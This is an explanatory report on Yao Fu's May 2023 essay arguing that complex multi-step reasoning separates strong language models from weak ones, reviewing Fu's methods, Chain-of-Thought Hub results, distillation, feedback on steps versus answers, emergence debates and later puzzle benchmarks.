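# Yao Fu's essay "Towards Complex Reasoning: the Polaris of Large Language Models"

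## What does the essay claim, and why did Fu write it in May 2023?

Yao Fu (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, published the essay *Towards Complex Reasoning: the Polaris of Large Language Models* on the website Notion on 1 May 2023. Fu argues that the ability to solve complex, multi-step problems is what separates strong language models from weak ones. The essay is also meant as a practical guide to training a model for that ability, writing prompts that bring it out, and measuring it. Fu started writing on 30 April and made the last changes on 9 May.

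A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and can then write text of its own. In the spring of 2023, the best-known product built on one was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022 and which ran on a model called GPT-3.5. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. The Polaris of the title is the North Star, which travellers once used to find their way, and Fu gives complex reasoning that role for the people who develop language models.

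Reasoning was already Fu's main subject. According to Fu's website, Fu was a doctoral student at Edinburgh under Mirella Lapata from 2020 to 2024, after degrees at Peking University and Columbia. Fu had also interned at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and in the essay thanks two colleagues from there, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot.

### How developers make a chatbot

Whether a small model can match a large one depends on where a model's abilities come from. Fu's doctoral thesis, *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), divides building and using a model into four stages. The first, pretraining, takes by far the most computation. Developers use tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a very large model to predict the next word across trillions of words and word fragments from web pages, textbooks, research papers and computer code. The resulting base model has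 learned a great deal, but it only continues text. OpenAI warns in *GPT-4*, its announcement of that model, that the base model needs careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, comes next. Developers train the base model on pairs of instructions and answers until it follows instructions, including kinds not in the examples. The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The fourth stage happens in use and doesn't change the model. A user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new question, and the model follows their pattern. Researchers call this few-shot prompting.

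If the solved examples include the working as well as the answer, the model tends to write out its own working too. Researchers call these intermediate steps a chain of thought. Writing them down helps because the model predicts each new line from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so it can reach the answer through several small steps instead of one hard one.

Fu and OpenAI both see pretraining as the main source of a model's abilities. Fu's thesis uses the word "unlock" for what fine-tuning does because, in Fu's view, the base model already has the abilities. OpenAI writes that GPT-4's capabilities seem to come mainly from pretraining, and that RLHF did not improve its exam results and, without deliberate effort, lowered them. If that is right, fine-tuning can cheaply give a small model the manner of a large one while leaving it with the abilities of a small base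 model.

### The small chatbots of spring 2023

Many people had drawn a more hopeful conclusion in the weeks before the essay. In February 2023 Meta had released LLaMA, a family of base models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Academic groups fine-tuned the smaller models on answers from OpenAI's models, producing Vicuna and Stanford's Alpaca, among others. The title of Vicuna's announcement in March credited it with 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

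Fu opens the essay by asking whether a much smaller model could perform about as well as GPT-3.5, as these models seemed to suggest. The answer mattered because no university could pay for pretraining at OpenAI's scale, but many could afford to fine-tune LLaMA. If the results were as good as they looked, size also mattered less than people had thought.

Fu doubted that conversation was the right test. Later the same month, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) put this more bluntly in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, which compares models on reasoning benchmarks. They wrote that turning a base model into a chatbot is relatively easy, and that in chitchat, Alpaca, Vicuna and similar models may seem like GPT-3.5 on the surface.

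Support soon came from researchers at Berkeley, who examined models that imitate ChatGPT. Yan Hang and colleagues summarised the result in August 2023, in a survey for the *Proceedings of the Frontier Forum* of CCL, a Chinese conference on computational linguistics. The imitators did well in some evaluations because their answers resembled ChatGPT's in form, but they fell short of it in knowledge and reasoning, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly changes how a model answers.

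### From casual conversation to complex tasks

Fu therefore needed a better test, and the argument for one starts from the difficulty of comparing language models. Models have many abilities, and one can be better at dialogue but worse at arithmetic than another, so which one seems ahead depends on the measure. Fu writes that finding the correct measure is crucial for developers.

Fu took the measure from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, and that the difference appears when "the complexity of the task reaches a sufficient threshold". Beyond that threshold, OpenAI said, GPT-4 was more reliable, more creative and able to handle much more nuanced instructions. For example, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Fu concluded from the passage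 about the threshold that complex tasks are likely to be the key differentiator between large and small language models.

Fu rests a lot on one passage in a company's announcement of its own product. OpenAI was comparing two of its models and did not attribute the gap to size. It could hardly have done so, since it was keeping GPT-4's size and the details of its training data secret, as Fortune (2023) reported at the time. Fu, not OpenAI, took "GPT-3.5 and GPT-4" to mean "small and large" and complex tasks to mean complex reasoning. A bar exam tests memory of the law as well as reasoning, and creativity is different from both.

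*Chain-of-Thought Hub* repeats the argument and adds an observation that fits it better. Google's researchers had found that larger versions of their model PaLM were clearly better at chain-of-thought reasoning. This comparison bears directly on what Fu wanted to show, because the models' sizes are known and the ability tested is reasoning. But it covers only one company's model, and it doesn't show whether reasoning separates models better than, say, factual knowledge does.

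A threshold of this kind is plausible because a modest difference in reliability grows into a large one over many steps. Suppose one model gets a single step right 95% of the time and another 80% of the time, and any mistake spoils the answer. On a one-step question they are 15 points apart, which a user might not notice in a short chat. If errors are independent, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is about 60% for the first model (0.95^10) and about 11% for the second. These figures are only an illustration, since real errors are not independent and a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes.

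### What makes a problem complex

Fu gives a fuller definition in the thesis, where "reasoning" refers to tasks on which a person would have to think slowly and deliberately, step by step. Fu admits that researchers have no agreed formal definition of machine reasoning. A problem can be complex because it needs a long chain of steps or because it is made up of several subproblems.

Fu illustrates the chain with a question from school arithmetic. Claire makes a three-egg omelette every morning; how many dozens of eggs does she eat in four weeks? The working goes like this:

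- A week has 7 days, so Claire eats 3 × 7 = 21 eggs a week.
- In four weeks she eats 4 × 21 = 84 eggs.
- A dozen is 12, so she eats 84 ÷ 12 = 7 dozen.

The sums are easy, but each one depends on the result of the one before, so a mistake in the first carries through to the end. The model also has to supply two facts that the question leaves out, the number of days in a week and the number of eggs in a dozen. Fu notes in the thesis that small models may lack even common knowledge such as the length of a week. They can therefore fail on a problem like this even if they can do the arithmetic.

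Fu illustrates the other form, decomposition, with a user asking a web-connected assistant whether Gemma 2 or Llama 3 scores higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The assistant has to find the web pages for both models, extract the scores and compare them, and each step takes a different skill. Such subproblems may come from different fields, and some are independent of each other. For example, the assistant can look up the two scores in either order. According to Fu, chains are typical of medium-difficulty problems within one subject, while decomposition is typical of harder tasks such as browsing the web. Most real tasks combine chains and decomposition.

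### Language models as an operating system

Fu's second motive concerns what people might build with language models. An operating system such as Windows matters mainly because of the programs other people write for it, and Fu expected language models to play a similar role. Developers would build applications on top of a model, users would state what they wanted in ordinary language, and the way people use computers would change. Fu thought this opportunity was probably larger than any single product, including ChatGPT.

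A model can only fill that role if it can carry out complicated instructions while interacting with tools, users and the rest of its environment. An assistant booking a trip, for example, must find out what the traveller wants, search for trains, notice that the cheap one arrives too late for the meeting, search again, and ask before it pays. Each step depends on the result of the last. A model that loses track of the task halfway is of little use even if it converses well, which is why Fu calls complex reasoning the foundation of the whole idea. Work in this direction had already begun. Fu and colleagues point to LangChain, a software toolkit that developers were using to build applications around language models.

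This second motive is a forecast that does not depend on the first, because applications could need reasoning even if it turned out to be a poor way of ranking models. Applications are also a harder test than school mathematics. A model may solve every school mathematics problem and still be bad at deciding when to search, or at handling a web page that lacks the number it needs. Fu and colleagues seem to have seen this gap, since they planned to add tests of calling outside programs to later versions of *Chain-of-Thought Hub*.

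### The essay among Fu's other writings

Fu was arguing for large models before ChatGPT existed. On 20 November 2022, Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) finished an essay about emergent abilities, which large models have and small ones seem to lack. The Chinese version, which followed in December, lists complex reasoning first among its examples. The essay was written for sceptical researchers who were used to fine-tuning small models. They needed a clear reason to switch, because large models were expensive and awkward to use, and their results might be only average. In a note to the Chinese version, Fu says the aim was to alert more people to a possible change in how the field works, and that ChatGPT then brought the change about.

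Three weeks after the first essay, on 11 December 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) released *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, in which they tried to trace ChatGPT's abilities back to the stages of its training. They hoped it would help others reproduce GPT-3.5. In China, Yan and colleagues reprinted a chart of OpenAI's models from Fu's work in their survey. They also cautioned that there was not yet very direct evidence for Fu's idea that training on code had suddenly improved the GPT models.

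By May 2023, few people doubted that ChatGPT was impressive, but Alpaca and Vicuna made it seem that a much smaller model could do most of what it did. Fu wrote *Towards Complex Reasoning* in response. Fu's thesis, two years later, lists the essay among the writings that heavily influenced it, and the thesis abstract repeats the essay's comparison with an operating system.

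## How did Fu think models could be made to reason better?

At the time of the essay, Fu was working on several methods for training or prompting a model to reason. The essay's introduction doesn't name any, but Fu's papers and thesis describe them, along with the experiments by other groups that Fu relied on.

The thesis gives a rough idea of how much each stage of development adds, using GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Meta's Llama 2 solves 14.6% of the problems with 7 billion parameters and 56.8% with 70 billion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, solves 58.5% with few-shot prompting, 77.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 85.2% after reinforcement learning. On these figures, increasing model size brings the biggest gain, but the later stages still add almost 27 points. Fu nevertheless believes that the quality of the base model limits what the later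 stages can achieve. These figures can't show whether he is right, because nobody knows what that limit was for Chinchilla.

### Continued training on scientific text

Developers who can't afford to pretrain a new model can take an existing base model and give it more next-word training on text of their choice. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google did this with Minerva. The researchers started from PaLM and collected 38.5 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of scientific papers and web pages with mathematics in them. They kept the formulas, which the usual cleaning of web pages tends to destroy. Ordinary text from PaLM's original training made up 5% of the mix.

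The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in a single attempt. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics.

| Parameters | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 52.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 56.5 | 58.8 |

The largest model almost quadrupled its score on MATH but gained only about two points on GSM8K, which suggests that the two benchmarks test different things. The competition problems in MATH call for theorems, techniques and notation that are rare in ordinary web text but common in scientific papers. The word problems in GSM8K need little beyond arithmetic. Their difficulty lies in putting the steps together, and training on scientific papers may do little to help a very large model with that.

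The smaller models' results complicate this reading. The middle model, with 62 billion parameters, gained 19 points on GSM8K, nearly as much as on MATH, so scientific text can help with word problems too. The largest model also had much less extra training, 26 billion tokens compared with 109 billion for the middle model, and Lewkowycz and colleagues call it "highly undertrained". But short training can't fully explain its smaller gain on GSM8K, because the same training added 25 points on MATH. It also had less room to improve on GSM8K, where it already solved more than half of the problems.

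On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM more than 60 times as large. So a small base model can outperform a much larger one on a particular kind of problem if its developers train it on the right text. The chatbots of spring 2023 gave less reason for optimism about small models.

*Chain-of-Thought Hub*, by Fu and colleagues, differs from the account here in two places. It lists Minerva as an instruction-tuned model, although Minerva's extra training was next-word prediction. It also gives the middle-sized PaLM's GSM8K score as 52.4%, which is Minerva's score, instead of 33.0%.

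### Training on code

In *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu and colleagues also concluded that complex reasoning probably came from training on computer code, according to a reader's summary, *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability*. They thought instruction tuning unlocks abilities a model already has, while training on code adds new ones. In *About Yao Fu*, Fu still mentions having written about the connection between code and reasoning in the "early days".

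Fu drew his evidence from the order in which OpenAI's models appeared. The first GPT-3 was poor at chain-of-thought reasoning, but code-davinci-002, a later model trained on both text and code, was good at it. On many tasks, the versions that OpenAI then tuned to follow instructions could not beat code-davinci-002, so the ability probably did not come from the tuning.

The idea is appealing because a program is a series of explicit steps in which later lines use values computed by earlier ones, much as in the question about Claire's omelettes. But OpenAI changed more than the amount of code between the two models. According to the reading notes, code-davinci-002 probably didn't even start from the original GPT-3. Better data of other kinds, or more training, could explain the improvement just as well.

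In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Fu and colleagues again used training on code to explain a difference in reasoning. Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters solved 50.9% of GSM8K, against 66.6% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and they wrote that this was "presumably because it is not trained on code". That is mistaken, since about 4.5% of LLaMA's training data was code from GitHub, and the Hub's own table shows the model solving 23.7% of a set of Python programming problems. LLaMA may well have seen less code than code-davinci-002, but that is a weaker explanation, and the two models differ in other ways.

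Only a controlled experiment can separate the effect of code from that of other factors. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) pretrained models of equal size on mixtures with different shares of code. They replaced ordinary text with code in one series and added code on top of the text in the other. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with a structured output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world.

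Other controlled experiments have mostly found that including code in pretraining or fine-tuning raises reasoning scores, though the size of the gain varies by subject. Fu was therefore probably right that code helps, at least with mathematical reasoning. It remains unclear how much of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 came from code, because OpenAI has not published the comparison that would show it.

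### Fine-tuning a small model on a large one's solutions

Fu's own experiment with supervised fine-tuning bears on the essay's opening question, whether a small model can perform like GPT-3.5. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) suspected that small models do badly because they spread limited capacity over too many tasks. In that case, a small model might reason much better about mathematics if its developers sacrificed its other abilities.

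GSM8K has about 7,000 training questions. The researchers had code-davinci-002 write 40 solutions to each and kept the roughly 130,000, a little under half, that ended in the correct answer. They then trained FlanT5 models on these solutions. FlanT5 is a family of instruction-tuned models from Google with between 250 million and 11 billion parameters. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation.

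The small model, or student, did more than copy the teacher's words. At each point in a solution, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability. After "3 × 7 =" it might give "21" a probability of 0.9 and "24" a probability of 0.05. The researchers trained the student to reproduce these probabilities, so that it also learned which alternatives the teacher found plausible. In mathematical terms, they minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence

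Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. The result is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

OpenAI disclosed probabilities for only the five most probable tokens at each point, so the researchers set the probabilities of all the others to zero. The teacher and student models also split text into tokens differently, so the researchers lined up the two versions of each solution with a method similar to one biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities where one teacher token matched exactly one student token, and elsewhere only from the token that actually appeared.

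The next table shows what the models gained and lost, again in percentages of correct answers. The researchers measured general ability with BigBench Hard, a varied collection of difficult tasks. The scores here are for chain-of-thought prompts.

| Parameters | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | BigBench Hard before | BigBench Hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 | 13.4 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
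| 760 million | 6.9 | 20.2 | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 | 22.4 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 | 27.1 | 41.8 | 0.0 |

After the training, the model with 760 million parameters did better on GSM8K than the 11-billion model did without it. Most of the gains carried over to three other sets of school word problems that the models had not trained on. Across all four sets, the 3-billion model gained an average of 10 points, while the largest model gained only about 5 and got worse on one set.

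This came with large losses on BigBench Hard. All four models' scores fell to zero or close to it when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, and the largest model fell from 47.4% to 19.6% when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The scores of zero probably exaggerate the loss of reasoning, because many of the tasks are multiple-choice and a model would earn some points by guessing. The models had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored.

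Even with this sacrifice, the 11-billion model solved 27.1% of GSM8K, while its teacher solved 63.1%. This suggests that fine-tuning alone could not turn a small model of that time into GPT-3.5, even in a single subject. But the specialised models' scores rose steadily with size, which weakens the case for a sharp divide between small and large models. Fu and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning might not be an emergent ability, although two months earlier Fu had put complex reasoning first among the examples of emergence.

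The format of the training data mattered too. When the researchers put solved examples before each training question, the model could afterwards answer with or without examples in the prompt, but when they left them out, it lost the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In the thesis, Fu concludes more broadly that developers should mix different kinds of instructions carefully, so that a model gets better at reasoning without losing its general ability.

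### Rewarding answers or steps

A model that learns from written solutions imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and developers reward the good ones. Ordinary RLHF rewards answers people are likely to prefer. In mathematics, developers can instead reward a correct final answer, which a program can check, or have people judge each step.

These rewards can favour different solutions. Suppose a model says that Claire eats 7 dozen eggs because a week has 7 days. The answer is right, but the reasoning is nonsense. Outcome-based feedback scores only the answer, so it gives this solution full marks and encourages more like it. Process-based feedback scores the steps and would give it no marks, but it is expensive because someone has to assess every line.

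Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using GSM8K. Models trained with feedback on answers made about as few wrong answers as those trained with feedback on steps, and needed much less labelling. Feedback on steps, or from a learned model that imitated it, produced sounder reasoning. Among solutions with a correct answer, Uesato and colleagues reduced the share containing faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the best earlier results to 3.4%. They generally recommend rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete check exists, and steps where it doesn't. In education, for example, the steps matter in their own right because students learn from them.

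Researchers had also begun to use such rewards in programming, where running the code shows whether it works. Checkable rewards like these later became central to training DeepSeek's R1. Fu's thesis, which could draw on later research, favours checking the reasoning steps for hard problems despite the cost.

In a memo of 29 June 2023, soon after the essay, Fu (2023) argued that RLHF should use a large reward model to score the answers of a smaller model. Fu thought OpenAI had wrongly done the reverse in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers of a model with 175 billion. The reward model runs only during training, but the other model has to run every time a user asks something, and Fu thought that anything above about 50 billion parameters would be too expensive for that. A small chatbot might therefore benefit from a large model's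 scores without the cost of running the large model for users. This was a proposal, and Fu warned that the memo might contain serious errors.

Fu also experimented with feedback in words. Fu's thesis describes a bargaining game in which language models negotiated with each other and tried to improve using another model's criticism. Whether they kept improving depended strongly on the base model and how well it followed instructions. This fits Fu's view that later stages build on abilities the base model already has.

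### Prompts with longer examples

Prompting requires no training. The essay's introduction describes it as a way to "fully release the model's reasoning ability", which again assumes that the model already has the ability. The best evidence for this came from Google, where Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put just eight worked examples in the prompt of the largest PaLM model. The model then achieved the best score on GSM8K at the time, beating even a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a second model to check its solutions.

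Most researchers who took up the method reused the same eight examples. In 2022, Fu, Peng and three colleagues asked which examples work best and concluded that those with the most steps do. They call using such examples complexity-based prompting. A step is a line of working. A question about the discount on a dress takes two steps, and one about planning study time around breaks takes nine. Fu reasoned that hard examples contain the easier ones.

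Longer examples also make the prompt longer, which might itself help. To check this, the researchers compared eight nine-step examples with 24 three-step examples, so that both prompts had 72 steps. The number of steps per example mattered most. If nobody has written solutions yet, researchers can pick the longest questions and write solutions only for those.

Fu applied the same idea to the model's output. Google's researchers had already found that a model does better if it writes several solutions and then gives the most common answer. With 40 solutions per problem, the largest Minerva went from 58.8% to 78.5% on GSM8K. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that there are many ways to get a question wrong but usually few to get it right, so the correct answer tends to recur. Fu's version counts only the answers from the solutions with the most steps.

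Suppose a model writes five solutions to the question about Claire's omelettes. Three of them miss that Claire has an omelette every day and multiply 3 eggs by 4 weeks to get 12, or one dozen.

| Solution | Steps | Answer in dozens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 7 |

A majority vote over all five gives the wrong answer, three to two, but a vote over only the three longest (C, D and E) gives the correct answer, two to one.

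Longer solutions can be more reliable, even though every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, because a short solution may have skipped something the model needed, as in A and B. Fu suspected that models often take such shortcuts. In the real experiments, the model wrote 50 solutions, and a vote among the longest 30 to 40 gave the best results. Since that vote still included most of the solutions, the benefit seems to come from throwing out the shortest ones. A vote among only the shortest solutions always gave worse results than a vote among all 50.

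These methods raised the GPT-3.5 models' scores by 5.3 percentage points on average and by up to 18. The models set new records on three sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, and on two other reasoning tasks. On a test of common sense, they only matched the best existing result. However, voting among 50 solutions takes roughly 50 times as much computation as writing one.

Longer examples suit problems with a chain of steps. Fu worked with Khot and others on decomposed prompting for problems with separate subproblems. In this method, the model splits the task and handles the parts one by one.

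Fu also observes that examples which work well in a prompt tend to work well for fine-tuning. Chains of thought are the clearest case, since researchers first used them in prompts and then found that fine-tuning on them improved models further. Developers can therefore test a kind of example cheaply in a prompt before training a model on thousands like it.

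## Does complex reasoning separate strong models from weak ones?

Later in May 2023, Fu and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, whose scores can be used to test the essay's claim. It compares 19 models on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, BigBench Hard, MMLU (knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese) and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

Fu and colleagues mostly used few-shot prompts with chains of thought, while most other comparisons at the time used answer-only prompts. They chose few-shot prompts because base models can follow solved examples but could look worse than they are when given only a question. They scored only the final answer, reasoning that a model is less likely to get it right if its steps are badly wrong.

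Some of the essay's scores come from its own tests, but most are copied from other papers, partly because models such as PaLM were not open to the public. The scores of any two models may therefore come from different prompts. Many scores are also missing, and only ten of the models have one for MATH. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU |
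|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 50.9 | 63.4 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 35.6 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 17.8 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 11.0 | 35.1 |

### Reasoning compared with general knowledge

If complex reasoning is the key differentiator, GSM8K should separate the models more than MMLU does. Among the LLaMA models, it barely does once guessing is taken into account. From the smallest to the largest, the score rises by 39.9 points on GSM8K and 28.3 on MMLU. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and only the 75 points above that measure ability. The gain is 40% of the full range on GSM8K and 38% of the 75-point range on MMLU.

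OpenAI's remark about a threshold referred to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 17.1 points on GSM8K and by 19.1 on MMLU, so MMLU, the broader exam, separates the two models at least as well as GSM8K does.

Fu's best evidence comes from the middle of the table, where GPT-3.5-turbo beats the largest LLaMA by 24.0 points on GSM8K but by only 3.9 on MMLU. Someone who looked only at MMLU would think Meta had almost caught up. Among the weakest models, MMLU shows the larger gap. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raises LLaMA's score by 11.8 points on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K. Which benchmark separates two models better seems to depend on how good the models are.

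Even the 24-point gap has other possible explanations, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-3.5 on more mathematics. MMLU is not a pure test of knowledge either, because many of its questions require reasoning.

### Did RLHF make the difference?

Five of the top six models in the Hub's table had gone through RLHF, and Fu and colleagues wrote that this "strongly indicates the effectiveness of RLHF". This is weak evidence, since those five models may have done better because they were larger or learned from better data. They came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not disclosed their sizes, and none of the small models in the table had gone through RLHF.

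A fairer comparison is between GPT-3.5-turbo and code-davinci-002, the base model OpenAI built it from, according to Fu and colleagues. GPT-3.5-turbo scores 8.3 points higher on GSM8K and 2.8 higher on MMLU, but the base model scores higher on BigBench Hard, 73.7% to 70.1%. PaLM-2, which the Hub also lists as a base model, scores higher than GPT-3.5-turbo on all three. RLHF may have helped with some kinds of reasoning, but these figures aren't enough to show that it did. The Hub's forecast that LLaMA could catch up with GPT-3.5 depends partly on the inference that RLHF helped.

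### What conversation hides

Fu's argument also depends on conversation being a poor test of a model's strength. The Hub doesn't measure conversation, so the evidence comes from the Berkeley study *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

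The workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20% to 15% on Natural Questions after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

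Gudibande and colleagues attribute the mismatch to style. Before the training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Workers who were not experts or had little time could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one. The researchers had also removed programming questions from the prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers.

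This strongly supports Fu's doubts about the small chatbots. It is weaker evidence that reasoning is the right thing to measure instead, because the researchers did not use GSM8K, and plain factual questions that need hardly any steps were enough to show the gap.

Another of their experiments shows the danger of relying on a single benchmark. They trained the same LLaMA on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, and its score on that benchmark rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's. Fu's own specialised models had likewise gained on GSM8K while losing most of their measurable ability on BigBench Hard, so a developer who is guided by one reasoning score can end up with a worse model.

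### Is there a threshold?

OpenAI wrote about a threshold in task complexity, but much of the research concerns a threshold in model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) stress that extrapolating from smaller models' results cannot predict emergent abilities, which only larger models have. If multi-step reasoning is emergent in this sense, it would separate large models from small ones more sharply than other abilities do.

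Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that such jumps might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, an all-or-nothing measure such as the share of exactly correct answers can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and successively larger models get each step right 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% of the time. If errors are independent, they solve about 3%, 11%, 35% and 90% of the problems. The ability seems to appear suddenly even though accuracy on each step improves gradually.

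Du and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some of the smooth measures are bad. One is the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the right answer. A model that gives every option 25% whatever the question gets a better Brier score than one that always puts 100% on option A, though neither has learned anything about the questions. An improvement can therefore reflect a change in how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and a smooth curve may hide the point at which the model starts to tell right answers from wrong ones.

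Du and colleagues still found tipping points with continuous measures, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). They proposed defining emergence by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. This matters for Fu's argument because a small model with enough good training can reach the same loss as a larger one. A loss threshold would therefore separate well-trained models, possibly including small ones, from poorly trained ones.

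Fu's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in performance. A user who asks for the total on an invoice needs the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in practice, regardless of how smoothly the underlying ability improves. In the Hub's own results, scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, with no sharp break. This is enough to make reasoning a useful measure, but it gives no reason to think that a sharp divide separates small models from large ones.

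### Faulty steps, leaked questions and full marks

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, but on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found faulty steps behind only a minority of correct answers. Scoring only final answers, as the Hub does, is therefore reasonable for a rough ranking in school mathematics. It is riskier on MMLU, where a model can guess. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that average accuracy over a fixed set of problems hides how a model's reasoning changes as the problems get harder.

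A model's training data may also include the answers to a benchmark, because developers train models on text from the internet, where the questions appear. Researchers at Apple found a possible case in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but the models scored lower. The 2025 questions were newer, so the training data probably included fewer of them.

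Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that their results no longer differ meaningfully. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the scores of the top five models on each of sixty text benchmarks. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimates that a benchmark stops distinguishing models at scores of about 90%. GPT-4 had already reached 92.0% on GSM8K when the Hub appeared, so the benchmark Fu and colleagues used to rank models had little room left to separate the strongest ones.

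The usual answer is to write harder problems, and multi-step reasoning suits this because a puzzle-maker can always add steps. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) reports that models from before late 2024 solved almost none of its logic puzzles, while the best model in March 2026 solved 27%. But such tests can also become too easy quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, three leading models solved no puzzles in any of three sets of 200, which included variants of sudoku. By October, newer models almost always solved the hard puzzles of one variant, called Snowflake, in under a minute. The two tests used different Snowflake puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a reasoning benchmark may separate the leading models for only a few months.

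### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

Puzzles also let researchers look directly for the kind of threshold OpenAI described. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. A program checked every move.

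The researchers compared reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. The two pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better, much as OpenAI's remark suggests. On the hardest puzzles, all the models failed completely. Harder puzzles therefore separated the models only within a certain range of difficulty. This fits the Hub's figures, where GSM8K was a better test for the middling LLaMA models than for the weakest.

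Shojaee and colleagues concluded more broadly that the reasoning models had not learned to solve such problems in a general way. The models wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the experiment. Some models had stopped partway through a list of moves, with a note that this was to avoid making it too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, and the models received a zero for failing to solve them. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, which is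 impossible with six or more pairs and three seats.

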